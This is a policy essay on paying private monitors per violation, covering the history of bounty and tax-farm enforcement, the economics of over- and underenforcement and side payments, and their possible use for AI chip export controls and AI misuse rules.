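# Paying private monitors per violation: the record of bounty enforcement and its use for AI rules

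## What bounty enforcement is and which AI rules it might enforce

Bounty enforcement pays private parties for each violation of a law that they detect or prove. The payment, or bounty, is often a share of the fine. England enforced much of its criminal and regulatory law this way for centuries. Landes and Posner (1974) recount in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that Parliament, towns and private firms paid for the capture and conviction of offenders, the Crown split fines with whoever had brought the case, and there were no public prosecutors. England gradually gave up the system during the nineteenth century. American governments used to pay many of their own officials for each conviction or for the tax evasion they uncovered, but had largely switched to salaries by the early twentieth century.

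Some writers on AI policy now want to bring bounties back. *Compare and Contrast*, a page on Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes the idea, argues that "The state doesn't need to catch violations—anyone can." *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and proposes bounties against AI development itself, with insurers charging more to anyone who has bought AI chips.

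Private monitors paid per violation might catch violations of AI rules that public agencies miss. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls on AI chips, has few staff for the job. In its 2025 budget request, BIS (2025) told Congress that each enforcement agent was handling an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads. In the same month, Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, counted only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. This shortage is a reason to seek outside help, but it does not by itself justify paying for that help per violation.

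### Who counts as a bounty enforcer

A salaried inspector may do the same work as a bounty hunter, but her pay doesn't depend on how many violations she finds. An auditor hired by the firm he audits also gets the same fee whatever he finds, and the firm paying him would rather he found nothing. Victims who sue want compensation for their own losses. Landes and Posner nevertheless think the antitrust class action has the essential features of bounty enforcement, presumably because the lawyers' stake drives the case more than any one victim's loss. Vigilantes decide guilt and inflict the punishment themselves, whereas a bounty enforcer normally needs a court or an agency to agree that a violation took place.

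The purest proposed version of bounty enforcement comes from the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, whose proposal prompted Landes and Posner to write. Private people and firms would investigate violations, catch the violators and prosecute them. A successful enforcer would keep the whole fine, and an unsuccessful one would have to reimburse the defendant's legal expenses. Landes and Posner treat blackmail as a related practice. A blackmailer also discovers a violation and makes the violator pay for it, up to whatever the violator would give to avoid punishment, but the money never passes through the state. When a monitor takes such money for not reporting a violation, or for settling below the legal penalty, it is called a side payment. Any scheme that pays people to find violations has to account for side payments.

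How much power the state gives private monitors matters as much as how much it pays them. Informers and whistleblowers may only report. A whistleblower reward pays for information, usually from an insider, that leads a public agency to collect a penalty, and the agency decides whether to pursue the tip. In a qui tam suit, a private person takes the violator to court on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery, without an agency first deciding whether the case is worth pursuing. Tax farmers, who bought the right to collect a tax from the state, could demand the money themselves. Privateers could seize ships, and bail agents can seize people. A false tip wastes some hours of an agency's time, but a wrongful seizure deprives someone of a ship or some days of freedom, often before any judge has looked at the matter.

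A licensed monitor of AI rules is a private firm or person whom the state authorises to look for violations and report them to a decision-maker. The monitor might also have the power to sue and, unlike an ordinary informer, would have some right to inspect material such as shipping records or a data centre's customer list.

### The rules and who enforces them now

Bounties might enforce two kinds of AI rule. The first forbids compute diversion, which means moving controlled AI chips, or access to their computing power, to users or uses that the law bars. The US version expanded on 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered users.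 They also need a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The second requirement changes what a monitor would have to look for. A smuggled server has to cross a border, and someone can photograph it in a warehouse, but remote access does not move the chips, and the violation may be a contract with a new customer. The rule covers such later changes of use even when the data centre's owner had no part in the original export.

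AI misuse, the other candidate, means the use of an AI system for a forbidden purpose, or a provider's breach of a legal duty to prevent such use. Such duties are new. A related duty, in Article 55(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the scope of that duty as legally uncertain because it depends so heavily on the definition of a serious incident. Salaried officials can use judgement to apply a vague definition, but monitors paid per violation and the firms they monitor need to know what counts as a violation.

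For chips, at least, the enforcer is clearly BIS. The Commerce Department (2026) told a House subcommittee that BIS handles both civil and criminal enforcement of the controls on dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. Its special agents investigate, and a separate office of analysts searches intelligence and public records for likely violators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Export Enforcement (EE)*. The bureau grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024, yet GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that it had no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

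The bureau may soon have many more agents. The largest item in its 2027 budget request is $151.9 million for 290 new agents and an increase in officers abroad from 25 to over 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House panel that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports. By BIS's count, penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, though one case, against the software firm Cadence, made up $95 million of the 2025 total. House Democrats, meanwhile, are seeking records on a Singapore chip investigation that officials may have mishandled, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

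So a fair comparison sets a bounty scheme against a larger BIS, not the BIS of 2024. The two can also work together. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) calls whistleblower programmes a potential "force multiplier" for other AI rules, including export controls, which assumes an agency that already has some capacity to enforce them.

### One shipment, from rule to reward

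Suppose a reseller in Malaysia orders servers with $100 million worth of advanced AI chips from an American supplier, names a local data centre as the customer, and sends the servers on to China. Several steps must succeed, one after another, before anyone can earn a bounty on this.

Bounty enforcement needs a rule that an outsider can apply. The export rule meets that requirement, because sending the chips to China without a licence is unlawful even if the paperwork lists Malaysia as the destination.

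Someone then has to notice the violation. Grunewald's likely witnesses include employees of exporters, server makers and distributors, and people at resellers and data centres in the countries through which chips pass. Outsiders sometimes detect violations too. The research firm TechInsights examined a Huawei AI chip and found signs that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made it. TSMC reported the matter to the US authorities after being told, but by then millions of chips had gone to China. The sole purpose of a bounty is to raise the detection probability, written *p*, which is the chance that a violator is caught and penalised.

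However, *p* depends on proving a violation as well as noticing it. Servers found in a Chinese warehouse show that somebody diverted them, but not that the American supplier or any particular middleman knew. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, and Grunewald reports that BIS is reluctant to impose even civil ones without evidence of positive "knowledge". An email showing that a sales manager knew who the real customer was would therefore be more useful than photographs of the warehouse. This favours insiders over outside monitors, who are better placed to find servers than emails.

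BIS must then collect the civil penalty, which can reach twice the value of the transaction, here $200 million. But the reseller may be a small company with no American assets, in which case BIS needs a foreign government's help and may find little to collect. By contrast, Applied Materials, the chip-equipment maker in Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), is a large American firm and could pay to settle allegations that it had sent controlled machinery to a restricted Chinese entity.

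The monitor's payment depends on that difference. Under the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a US bill that has passed the Senate, a whistleblower would get 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty, according to Grunewald. That is $20 million to $60 million if BIS collects the full $200 million, but $500,000 to $1.5 million for the same information if BIS can collect only $5 million from the reseller. The reward depends on the violator's wealth and hardly at all on the harm done. A retainer, paid whether or not the monitor finds a violation, would keep a monitor working on poor violators, but it would also pay a monitor who finds no violations.

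Finally, someone has to check the monitor. Grunewald worries about false and exaggerated reports, and points to the safeguards of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which makes whistleblowers swear to their information and bars those who file frivolous reports from filing again. It is harder to catch a monitor who takes money to stay silent. If the reseller has the cash and expects the full penalty, it could offer the monitor $70 million not to report the shipment. The monitor would receive more than the largest possible reward, the reseller would save $130 million, and no one else would learn of the deal. A state might ask monitors to post a surety bond, a guarantee that they forfeit if they break stated terms, but the bond has no effect until someone discovers the side payment.

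Honest monitors can also enforce badly. If reporting paperwork errors pays nearly as well as reporting smuggling and takes a tenth of the effort, monitors will look for paperwork errors. This leads to overenforcement, meaning more enforcement than its benefits justify, which can occur alongside underenforcement of serious cases. Over time, monitors or the firms they watch may also shape the rules in their own favour, which is known as capture.

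### Why governments moved to salaries

Governments have paid bounties for enforcement before, on a large scale, and have mostly stopped. The fullest account for the United States is *Against the Profit Motive* (2013), a book by the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, who summarises it in *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government* (2014). Nineteenth-century prosecutors took a fee for every conviction, and tax collectors took a percentage of the evasion they uncovered. Parrillo distinguishes these bounties, which rewarded officials for doing things to people who would resist, from "facilitative payments", which people made for services they wanted, such as citizenship papers or title to a homestead. Facilitative payments made officials obliging, sometimes too obliging, and legislators abolished them for reasons that have little to do with enforcement.

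Early American enforcement relied on neighbours. Constables, grand jurors and town assessors served part-time for little or no pay, and this worked while the laws matched what the community already believed. From about the middle of the nineteenth century, legislatures began to impose laws that many communities did not accept, including permanently high tariffs, federal excise taxes and bans on alcohol and gambling. Parrillo calls this "alien imposition". Unpaid constables did not want to raid their neighbours' stills, so lawmakers offered them money to do it. Congressman Thomas B. Reed observed in 1887 that the whole community wakes up to catch a murderer, but that no community had ever roused itself against smuggling, in a passage from Parrillo's *Against the Profit Motive* quoted in the Cato Institute's review. Chip controls are also an alien imposition when they depend on people in other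 countries. A bounty would give a warehouse clerk in Malaysia, who otherwise has no particular reason to care about American export law, a reason to do so.

Bounties produced enforcement but, on Parrillo's account, not compliance. People who thought an official was after their money resisted him more, or at least no less, and lawmakers concluded that a government with ambitious laws needs some goodwill from the people who dislike those laws. Salaries were meant to make officials look disinterested. Customs is the closest historical parallel to chip exports. According to the Cato review, merchants had complied "willingly if loosely" under indulgent officials, but once Congress gave those officials a share of the penalties, trust collapsed and importing became a contest between evasion and detection. Ariens (2014), reviewing *Against the Profit Motive*, adds that bounty hunters applied the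 law mercilessly and in some cases fraudulently.

Parrillo has a good argument against the standard explanation for the move to salaries, which treats it as one part of the rise of career bureaucracy. Salaries often arrived without the other parts. District attorneys, for example, got salaries but still had to stand for election every few years. His evidence that bounties made resistance worse is thinner. He says only that they "quite possibly" did, and relies on modern psychology for support. Trust also doesn't explain every case. Birmingham, Alabama, paid its police partly by the arrest, and the police arrested so many black workers that workers left for other towns. Pressure from employers who were short of labour ended the scheme.

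The retreat from bounties was also incomplete. An 1874 statute provided compensation for people who detected smuggled goods. Congress repealed that section in 1922, but the notes to the US Code, reproduced by CustomsMobile, list corresponding provisions in the Tariff Act of 1930. Nicholas Bagley, replying to Parrillo in *Medicare and Profit Motive* (2014), says that fees and bounties lasted as long as they did because they were useful. Salaries also don't remove the profit motive from public office. The Cato reviewer mentions prosecutors who chase headlines to win higher office. *Profit Driven Prosecution and the Competitive Bidding Process* (2016) quotes a federal report that city leaders in Ferguson, Missouri, pressed police officers to write citations to fund the budget. Lutnick's promise that new agents will pay for themselves also reflects a profit motive, even if the agents receive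 none of the fines.

For AI rules, the argument that bounties damage trust has force when the targets are chip makers, cloud companies and honest distributors, but very little when they are smugglers, who have no goodwill to lose. An agency learns a good deal from what legitimate companies volunteer, as it did when TSMC came forward. A compliance officer who suspects that every question comes from someone on commission will probably volunteer less. Relations between these companies and the government are already under some strain, even without bounties. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (CSIS, 2026) notes that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed.

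Parrillo doubts that the old lesson fully applies to modern private enforcement. The profit-seekers he studied were nearly all sworn officers, or contractors doing work that only the government could hire them to do. The lawyers who bring qui tam suits today have much looser ties to the state, so the state can still present itself as disinterested, and the strongest investigative powers stay with officials who earn no commission. Licensing private monitors would undo part of that separation. A monitor with a government licence, a right to inspect data centres and a cut of the fines would look, to the people under inspection, rather like the "tax ferrets" of the nineteenth century, who hunted for undeclared property for a share of the tax.

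## How the size of the payment sets the amount of enforcement

When monitors keep the fines, each fine has to both deter violators and pay for catching them. Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether a fine can do both, and for the most part it can't. A fine high enough to deter violators may attract more monitoring than the rule is worth. For very harmful violations, the problem is too little monitoring, because deterring nearly everyone leaves almost no fines to pay the monitors.

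Suppose 1,000 firms can each break a rule once, and their gains from doing so range evenly from $0 to $100,000. The fine is $200,000, the most any of them could pay. Catching a share *p* of the violators costs $40 million × *p*, however many violators there are, so catching a fifth of them costs $8 million and catching half costs $20 million. A firm breaks the rule if it would gain more than the expected fine, which is *p* × $200,000. At *p* = 0.2 the expected fine is $40,000, so the 400 firms that would gain less than this comply and the other 600 violate. The model, though not the dollar amounts, comes from Polinsky's *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1979).

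### Becker's case for high fines and low detection

The modern economics of enforcement begins with *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker asks how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. The answer is rarely zero, because catching offenders is expensive. By his figures, American police and courts in 1965 spent about $2,000 for each person arrested for a major felony. In his account, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money.

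If violators care only about the expected fine, many combinations of fine and *p* deter equally well. An $80,000 fine with *p* = 0.5 gives an expected fine of $40,000, and so does a $200,000 fine with *p* = 0.2. The same 400 firms comply either way, but detection costs $20 million with the first combination and $8 million with the second. So whatever the harm from a violation, the government should set the fine as high as violators can pay and save money on detection.

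There are reasons to doubt the extreme version of this advice. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. If they are right, a high fine with a low *p* deters less than a lower fine with a higher *p*, even when the expected fine is the same. Polinsky adds that when violators dislike risk, the best fine is generally below the maximum and the best *p* is higher.

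How low *p* should go depends on the harm each violation does. In the example, each extra percentage point of *p* costs $400,000 and deters 20 more firms, or $20,000 per firm. Society avoids the harm those firms would have done but also loses their gains, which economists in this tradition count as a benefit. It should therefore raise *p* until the harm from a violation exceeds the next firm's gain by only $20,000. If each violation does $60,000 of harm, the best *p* is 0.2, where the next firm to be deterred would gain $40,000. At $100,000 of harm, the best *p* is 0.4. At $120,000 or more, it is 0.5, where the expected fine reaches $100,000 and no firm violates the rule.

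It may seem perverse to count a smuggler's profit as a benefit to society, and Polinsky and Shavell (2005) acknowledge in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that some writers object to counting such gains. They say that leaving the gains out would call for more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. Leaving them out is probably the better assumption for chip controls, and it strengthens the case for a high *p*.

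### What happens when enforcers keep the fine

Becker assumes that enforcers do what the government wants, but a salaried inspector may not. He earns nothing extra by reporting a violation, while the violator would pay up to $200,000 to stop him. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed private enforcement largely to prevent this kind of bribery. If the enforcer receives the full $200,000 for a successful case, the violator would not offer him more to drop it. They also thought that competition among private enforcers could reproduce the results of the best public enforcement.

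Landes and Posner replied that competition would produce too much enforcement. In their model, anyone may enter the enforcement business, and whoever first catches and convicts a violator collects the fine. Newcomers can make money as long as catching and convicting a violator costs less on average than the fine, so they keep entering until total fine income equals total cost.

In the example, monitors at *p* = 0.2 catch 120 of the 600 violators, collect $24 million and spend $8 million. The $16 million profit attracts more monitors, which raises *p*. At *p* = 0.4, only 200 firms still violate. Monitors catch 80 of them, collect $16 million and spend $16 million, so nobody else has a reason to enter.

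| Share of violators caught (*p*) | Firms that violate | Firms caught | Fine income | Cost of monitoring | Bounty at which monitors break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 80 | $16m | $4m | $50,000 |
| 0.2 | 600 | 120 | $24m | $8m | $66,667 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 120 | $24m | $12m | $100,000 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | $16m | $16m | $200,000 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 45 | $9m | $18m | $400,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $20m | no bounty is enough |

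If each violation does $60,000 of harm, competition therefore gives twice the best *p*. The extra monitoring costs $8 million and prevents 400 violations, which would have done $24 million of harm but also gained the firms $24 million. The $8 million is wasted, so society is only as well off as it would be with no enforcement.

Landes and Posner trace the problem to how private enforcers respond to a high fine. If enforcers caught every violator, the right fine would equal the harm, and a higher fine would properly attract more enforcement, as a higher price for wheat attracts more wheat. But a government that follows Becker sets the fine above the harm so that it can spend less on detection, while private enforcers respond to the high fine by spending more.

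Suppose the fine is $100,000, and enforcers who spend $30,000 per violation catch 30 per cent of violators. Each catch costs them $100,000, so they break even. If the government doubles the fine, enforcers can spend until each catch costs $200,000, perhaps by spending $100,000 per violation to catch 50 per cent. The higher fine may deter so many people that the enforcement industry shrinks. Even so, enforcers spend more on each remaining violation, so the probability of being caught, *p*, rises, whereas a public agency would have lowered it.

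Whether a higher fine raises *p* depends on how detection works. Landes and Posner assume that *p* depends on spending *per violation*, as it might if monitors investigated suspicious shipments one at a time. In Polinsky's model, a given *p* costs the same whether there are 600 violators or six, as it might if monitors had to visit every data centre on a list. A higher fine can then reduce the number of violators so much that *p* falls. If firms could pay a $400,000 fine, competition in the example would give *p* = 0.225 instead of 0.4. The best *p* for $60,000 of harm would drop to 0.125, so there would still be too much enforcement even though the higher fine had lowered *p*.

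Landes and Posner compare private enforcement only with the best public enforcement. They say that arguing for actual public agencies over private enforcement would require a theory of how those agencies behave. An understaffed agency might well do worse than an industry with too many monitors.

### One enforcer instead of many

Each additional catch helps deter violations, leaving fewer for every monitor to catch, but competing monitors ignore this effect. Polinsky and Shavell compare the result to overfishing a common pool. A single firm with the exclusive right to enforce would account for the effect and stop sooner. In the example, that firm would choose *p* = 0.2, where its profit peaks at $16 million. That value of *p* happens to be exactly right for violations that do $60,000 of harm.

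Landes and Posner think a monopolist would still overenforce in general, though it would enforce less than competing firms at any given fine. They also say the state could get the same outcome by owning the right to bring each case and selling these rights to enforcers. In *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, Garoupa and Klerman consider a government that auctions the whole monopoly for a fixed sum, which would bring the $16 million profit into the treasury. Tax farming worked in much the same way.

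A monopoly may also be cheaper to run, because several monitors investigating the same reseller repeat each other's work. Polinsky and Shavell point out that private parties may struggle to recover the cost of expensive but worthwhile information systems, such as a fingerprint database. A register of advanced chips and their locations would presumably raise the same difficulty, because competing monitors would all want to use it without paying for it.

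Another weakness of paying the first successful enforcer is that a violator who hears that an enforcer is close can turn himself in and collect his own fine. Landes and Posner imagine a thief who takes property worth $10 and faces a 1 per cent chance of a $1,000 fine, so his expected punishment is $10 per theft. If he can always report himself in time, and only has to return what he took, his expected punishment drops to 10 cents. The law could bar offenders from collecting, but they could hire someone else to collect for them, so a smuggler with a friendly monitor would have little to fear from even the largest fine. Licensing might help, since the state could check who owns a monitor before letting it claim fines.

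### Wrongful penalties

Enforcement also penalises innocent people, and a monitor earns the same whether or not the person it convicts is guilty. Landes and Posner still doubt that private enforcers would frame people more often than public ones. True claims are usually easier to prove than false ones, so framing someone is normally a poor investment, and a private enforcer may care more than an official about the cost of a failed prosecution. Landes and Posner acknowledge that public enforcers, who are not paid per conviction, may care more about deterrence and less about the number of convictions.

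Landes and Posner assume that a fixed share of cases ends with an innocent person being convicted by honest mistake. More enforcement then means more mistakes, unless it deters so many violations that the number of cases falls. That happens in the example, where raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the number of penalties from 120 to 80. If one penalty in twenty is mistaken, wrongful penalties fall from six to four. Landes and Posner also expect the best fine to be lower under private enforcement, so that each mistake does less damage.

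The assumption of a fixed error rate is the weak point here. The number of violators among 1,000 firms falls from 600 at *p* = 0.2 to 200 at *p* = 0.4. As violators become scarcer, monitors who depend on catches for income have more reason to bring doubtful cases, and a larger share of their suspects will be innocent.

### Why private enforcers do too little when harm is large

So far the danger has been too much enforcement, but Polinsky showed that when violations do enough harm, the danger is too little. This is because private enforcers must at least break even, and good deterrence leaves few fines to collect.

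In the example, competition leads to *p* = 0.4 whether a violation does $20,000 of harm or $1 million, because the harm affects neither the monitors' income nor their costs. A legislature would normally respond to greater harm by raising the fine, but here the fine is already as much as the firms can pay. Once the harm reaches $120,000, the best *p* is 0.5. Raising *p* from 0.4 to 0.5 would cost only $4 million more and would stop the last 200 violations. No private monitor would do it, however, because it would also eliminate the monitors' entire $16 million of income.

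How much this matters depends on the harm each violation does. At $120,000 per violation, stopping at *p* = 0.4 leaves society only $2 million worse off than complete deterrence would. At $1 million per violation, the 200 remaining violations do $200 million of harm that another $4 million of monitoring would have prevented. A public agency would then be far better than competing private monitors, even if its costs were twice as high and it spent $40 million to deter everyone. Polinsky proves that when fines can deter everyone, there is always some level of harm above which a public agency is the better choice, however much more it costs. The same is true when some violators cannot be deterred, provided they are few enough.

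A monopolist starts to underenforce at an even lower level of harm. It stays at *p* = 0.2, which is too little once the harm exceeds $60,000. Private underenforcement can therefore arise even when the best policy would deter well under half of potential violators. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later model of a single monitor paid per detection, strengthens Polinsky's argument that such a monitor holds back because deterrence cuts its revenue.

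Polinsky's result limits Landes and Posner's conclusion rather than refuting it. In the example, competition overenforces when a violation does less than $100,000 of harm, gets *p* right at $100,000, and underenforces above that. Polinsky also lets the costs of the systems differ. In one of these cases, monopoly is the cheapest to run, competition costs more, and a public agency costs the most. Monopoly is then best for fairly small harms, competition for a middle range, and the agency for large ones.

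Nobody has a good estimate of the harm from a diverted shipment of AI chips, but governments justify chip controls on grounds of national security and presumably believe that the harm greatly exceeds the reseller's profit. If they are right, the main danger for serious diversion is underenforcement. Paperwork errors are more likely to be enforced too much than too little.

### Friedman's reply

Friedman (1984) argued in *Efficient Institutions for the Private Enforcement of Law* that small changes to the rules would remove the inefficiency that Landes and Posner had found. Courts would fix the *expected* punishment and let the actual fine vary with the enforcer's success rate. If a court sets the expected fine at $40,000, an enforcer who catches half of all violators may fine each one caught $80,000, and an enforcer who catches a fifth may fine each one $200,000.

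The enforcer's choice no longer affects how many firms violate, because they face the same expected fine whatever he chooses. His income from fines also stays the same, at $40,000 per violation. He can increase his profit only by finding the cheapest combination of *p* and fine, which in the example is *p* = 0.2 with a $200,000 fine, so the most profitable policy is now the one Becker recommended. Friedman also deducts the cost of collecting the fine from what the enforcer receives, so that he has no reason to impose fines that cost more to collect than they bring in.

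This elegant solution requires the court to know each enforcer's *p*, and therefore how many violators nobody caught. Polinsky considers paying enforcers according to their detection rate and concludes that an agency may find their claims very expensive or impossible to verify. He thinks this would certainly be so for violations that people can conceal, such as securities fraud and price fixing. The same applies to chip smuggling, which people can also conceal.

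Friedman's rule also fails for very harmful violations. If the court sets the expected fine at $100,000, the right level for harm of $120,000 or more, no firm violates and the enforcer earns nothing for his work.

### Bounties below the fine and the room for side payments

A simpler way to limit overenforcement is to leave the fine at $200,000 and pay monitors less than that. Landes and Posner discuss this both as a tax on enforcers and as a bounty that the state sets below the cost of the punishment to the violator. Under competition, monitors keep entering until their bounties just cover their costs. In the example this gives:

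bounty = $40,000 ÷ (1 − 2*p*)

A bounty of about $67,000 therefore produces *p* = 0.2, the best level for $60,000 of harm. At that level, 600 firms violate, monitors earn $8 million in bounties, and the state keeps the remaining $16 million in fines. Polinsky proves that under competition some bounty always brings *p* to the best level or as close to it as one likes.

When the bounty is smaller than the fine, the violator and the monitor can both gain from a side payment. A violator would pay up to $200,000 to avoid a report, and a monitor would accept anything above $67,000. Becker and Stigler's scheme removed this incentive by giving the enforcer the whole fine, but reducing the bounty to prevent overenforcement restores it.

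Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, work out when the two sides will make such a deal. Let *f* be the fine, *r* the reward for reporting, and *q* the chance that the authorities discover the deal. A side payment occurs if

*q* × (violator's fine for bribery + monitor's fine for bribery) < *f* − *r*

The left-hand side is what the violator and monitor can together expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what they save by not reporting. If the authorities discover one deal in ten, the two bribery fines in the example must total at least $1.33 million to prevent side payments. The violator can pay only $200,000 of that, so the monitor would need to risk losing more than $1.1 million over a $67,000 bounty. The penalty would therefore deter only monitors who have a lot of money to lose. For the $100 million chip shipment in the previous section, with a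 $200 million penalty and a top reward of $60 million, the two fines would need to total $1.4 billion.

Such deals also require some trust, since a monitor could take the money and then demand more. Polinsky and Shavell answer that the monitor can hand over his evidence or agree not to collect any, and that he may want a reputation for honouring his bargains. Handing over evidence works better for paper than for digital records, because a smuggler who buys an incriminating email can't be sure that the monitor hasn't kept a copy.

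#### Who else knows about the violation

Competition among monitors can make bribes pointless. Landes and Posner observe that bribing one enforcer does not stop another from bringing the case, unless the first has a "corner" on the evidence. In Garoupa and Klerman's model, when many enforcers know about a violation, each can demand his own payment, and the violator cannot ensure his safety however many bribes he pays. Bribery is profitable when only one enforcer knows and the reward is below the fine. A monopolist is always the only enforcer who knows, so the system that was best at avoiding duplicated work is also the easiest to corrupt.

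When designing licences for AI monitors, it matters how many monitors can detect the same violation. Several might spot a warehouse full of servers or an odd pattern in public shipping records, but only one may have access to a particular data centre's customer list. If a state makes that access exclusive to protect confidentiality, the monitor could take a bribe to stay silent about violations it finds.

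In Garoupa and Klerman's model, side payments can also increase the amount of monitoring, even as they weaken each penalty. Suppose that every violator whom a monitor catches pays him a little over $67,000 to keep quiet. At *p* = 0.2, the expected cost of a violation falls from $40,000 to about $13,000, and 867 firms violate instead of 600. With so many violators to charge, monitoring becomes profitable again, and more monitors enter until *p* reaches 0.6. At that point 600 firms violate, the same number as under honest enforcement, but monitoring costs three times as much ($24 million instead of $8 million) and the state receives no fines.

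#### The cost of higher rewards

The state could raise the reward until side payments were no longer worthwhile, but a higher reward also gives monitors more reason to accuse the innocent. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish *framing*, in which an enforcer reports an innocent person, from *extortion*, in which he takes money not to report one. Both weaken deterrence, because a person who may have to pay even if he complies has less to lose by violating.

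In their numerical example, the fine is $10,000 and the probability of detection is 0.11, so the expected penalty under honest enforcement is $1,100. If enforcers take bribes of $7,000 instead of imposing the fine, the expected cost of violating falls to $770. If they can also extort $7,000 from some innocent people, the expected cost of complying rises to $231. Deterrence depends on the difference between these two costs, which is $539, less than half of the original $1,100.

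The best reward in their model is either the highest one that keeps framing unprofitable, in which case the state tolerates bribery, or the lowest one that prevents bribery, in which case it tolerates extortion. The two amounts are equal only in a special case. They also find that the state should not punish extortion, because enforcers who can no longer extort money from innocent people may frame them instead, which is worse. They note that this conclusion can change under different assumptions.

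A reward too small to end bribery can still make bribes larger, because the violator has to compensate the enforcer for the lost reward. Property owners in Pakistan's Punjab reported higher bribes where the province began paying its tax collectors by results.

#### A defence of side payments

In *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century*, Friedman (1995) defends "compounding", in which a private prosecutor dropped criminal charges in return for payment. He argues that the payment still punished the violator and rewarded the person who caught him. Prosecution was expensive, and a conviction brought the victim no damages. One man spent about £66 to convict a horse thief, when a horse was worth between £10 and £50, and the court repaid only £38. The chance of a settlement gave victims a reason to prosecute, and a thief who settled, and might otherwise have been hanged,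 in effect paid a fine.

Friedman calls this a conjecture, and his evidence is mixed. In one set of cases from Essex, 28 of 227 prosecutors who had promised to appear failed to bring an indictment, and only two of those 28 forfeited the money they had pledged. So a prosecutor could apparently drop a case without much risk. But Friedman concedes that the small share who failed to indict counts against the idea that most cases ended in settlement, although the figure leaves out anyone who took money before filing charges.

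The defence also fits theft better than smuggling. The eighteenth-century prosecutor was usually the victim, so the payment made up for a loss. A monitor who settles privately with a chip smuggler has suffered no loss, and the settlement leaves the chips where they are and the government unaware of the smuggling route.

### Paying for monitoring when there is nothing to find

A bounty below the fine is ineffective for very harmful violations. Under the formula, a detection level of *p* = 0.4 requires a bounty of $200,000, which equals the fine. Any higher level requires a bounty larger than the fine, such as $400,000 at *p* = 0.45.

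If the bounty is larger than the fine, a monitor can profit by paying a firm to break the law and then collecting the reward. Garoupa and Klerman call this "collusion." With a $400,000 bounty and a $200,000 fine, a monitor could give a firm $300,000 to commit a violation and be caught. After the firm paid the fine, each would be $100,000 ahead. Garoupa and Klerman's remedy is never to set the reward above the fine, but this also rules out using bounties to raise *p* above 0.4.

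In the example, the number of firms caught peaks at *p* = 0.25, and monitoring beyond that point catches fewer firms. A monopolist will therefore never go past the peak, however large the bounty. Polinsky shows that a more elaborate payment schedule does not solve this if it depends only on the number of violators caught. For any *p* beyond the peak, some lower *p* yields the same number of catches at less cost, and the monopolist will choose the lower one.

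At *p* = 0.5 nobody violates, so monitors earn no bounties, however large the bounty is set. Monitoring still costs $20 million, because firms comply only while they expect monitors to be looking, and a retainer has to cover that cost. In practice some violators will always remain, including those whose gains exceed any fine they could pay. Their fines would provide some bounty income, unless their assets are out of reach.

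In eighteenth-century England, associations for the prosecution of felons worked like a retainer. Friedman describes them as typically having twenty to a hundred local members, who each paid a fixed sum into a common fund. The fund paid to prosecute anyone who committed a crime against a member, and the association published its members' names in the local newspaper. Some historians regard these associations as a form of insurance. Friedman thinks their main purpose was to convince thieves that members would prosecute, since the money was already there. If so, members benefited from their payments even when no one stole from them.

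The merchant could at least count his own stock. A government that pays AI monitors a retainer has no such check. If a monitor reports no violations, the government can't tell whether the monitor deterred them all or didn't look.

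## Selling the right to collect: tax farming

For about two thousand years, governments sold private businessmen the right to collect taxes, a practice called tax farming. The state auctioned a lease on a tax, such as customs duties. The winner paid a fixed rent, often partly in advance, and kept whatever he collected above it. If the rent was £100,000 and collection cost £15,000, a tax farmer who collected £130,000 made £15,000, and one who collected £110,000 lost £5,000. Tax farms are the best historical evidence on what happens when a state sells a monopoly on enforcement.

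Coşgel and Miceli (2007), in *Tax Collection in History*, classify the ways of paying a tax collector by what the government has to measure. If he earns a salary, the government has to supervise his work. If he gets a share of the revenue, it has to check how much he collected. If he pays a fixed rent for the right to collect, it only needs to know what the tax is worth, and if it auctions that right, the bidders estimate the value instead.

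Tax farming also made bribery less attractive, because a farmer who let a smuggler through lost the duty, while a salaried customs officer lost nothing. The farmers still had to watch their own clerks. Elizabeth I began farming out the English customs in 1568. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France*, cite the view that she got more from her farmers than she ever had from direct collection.

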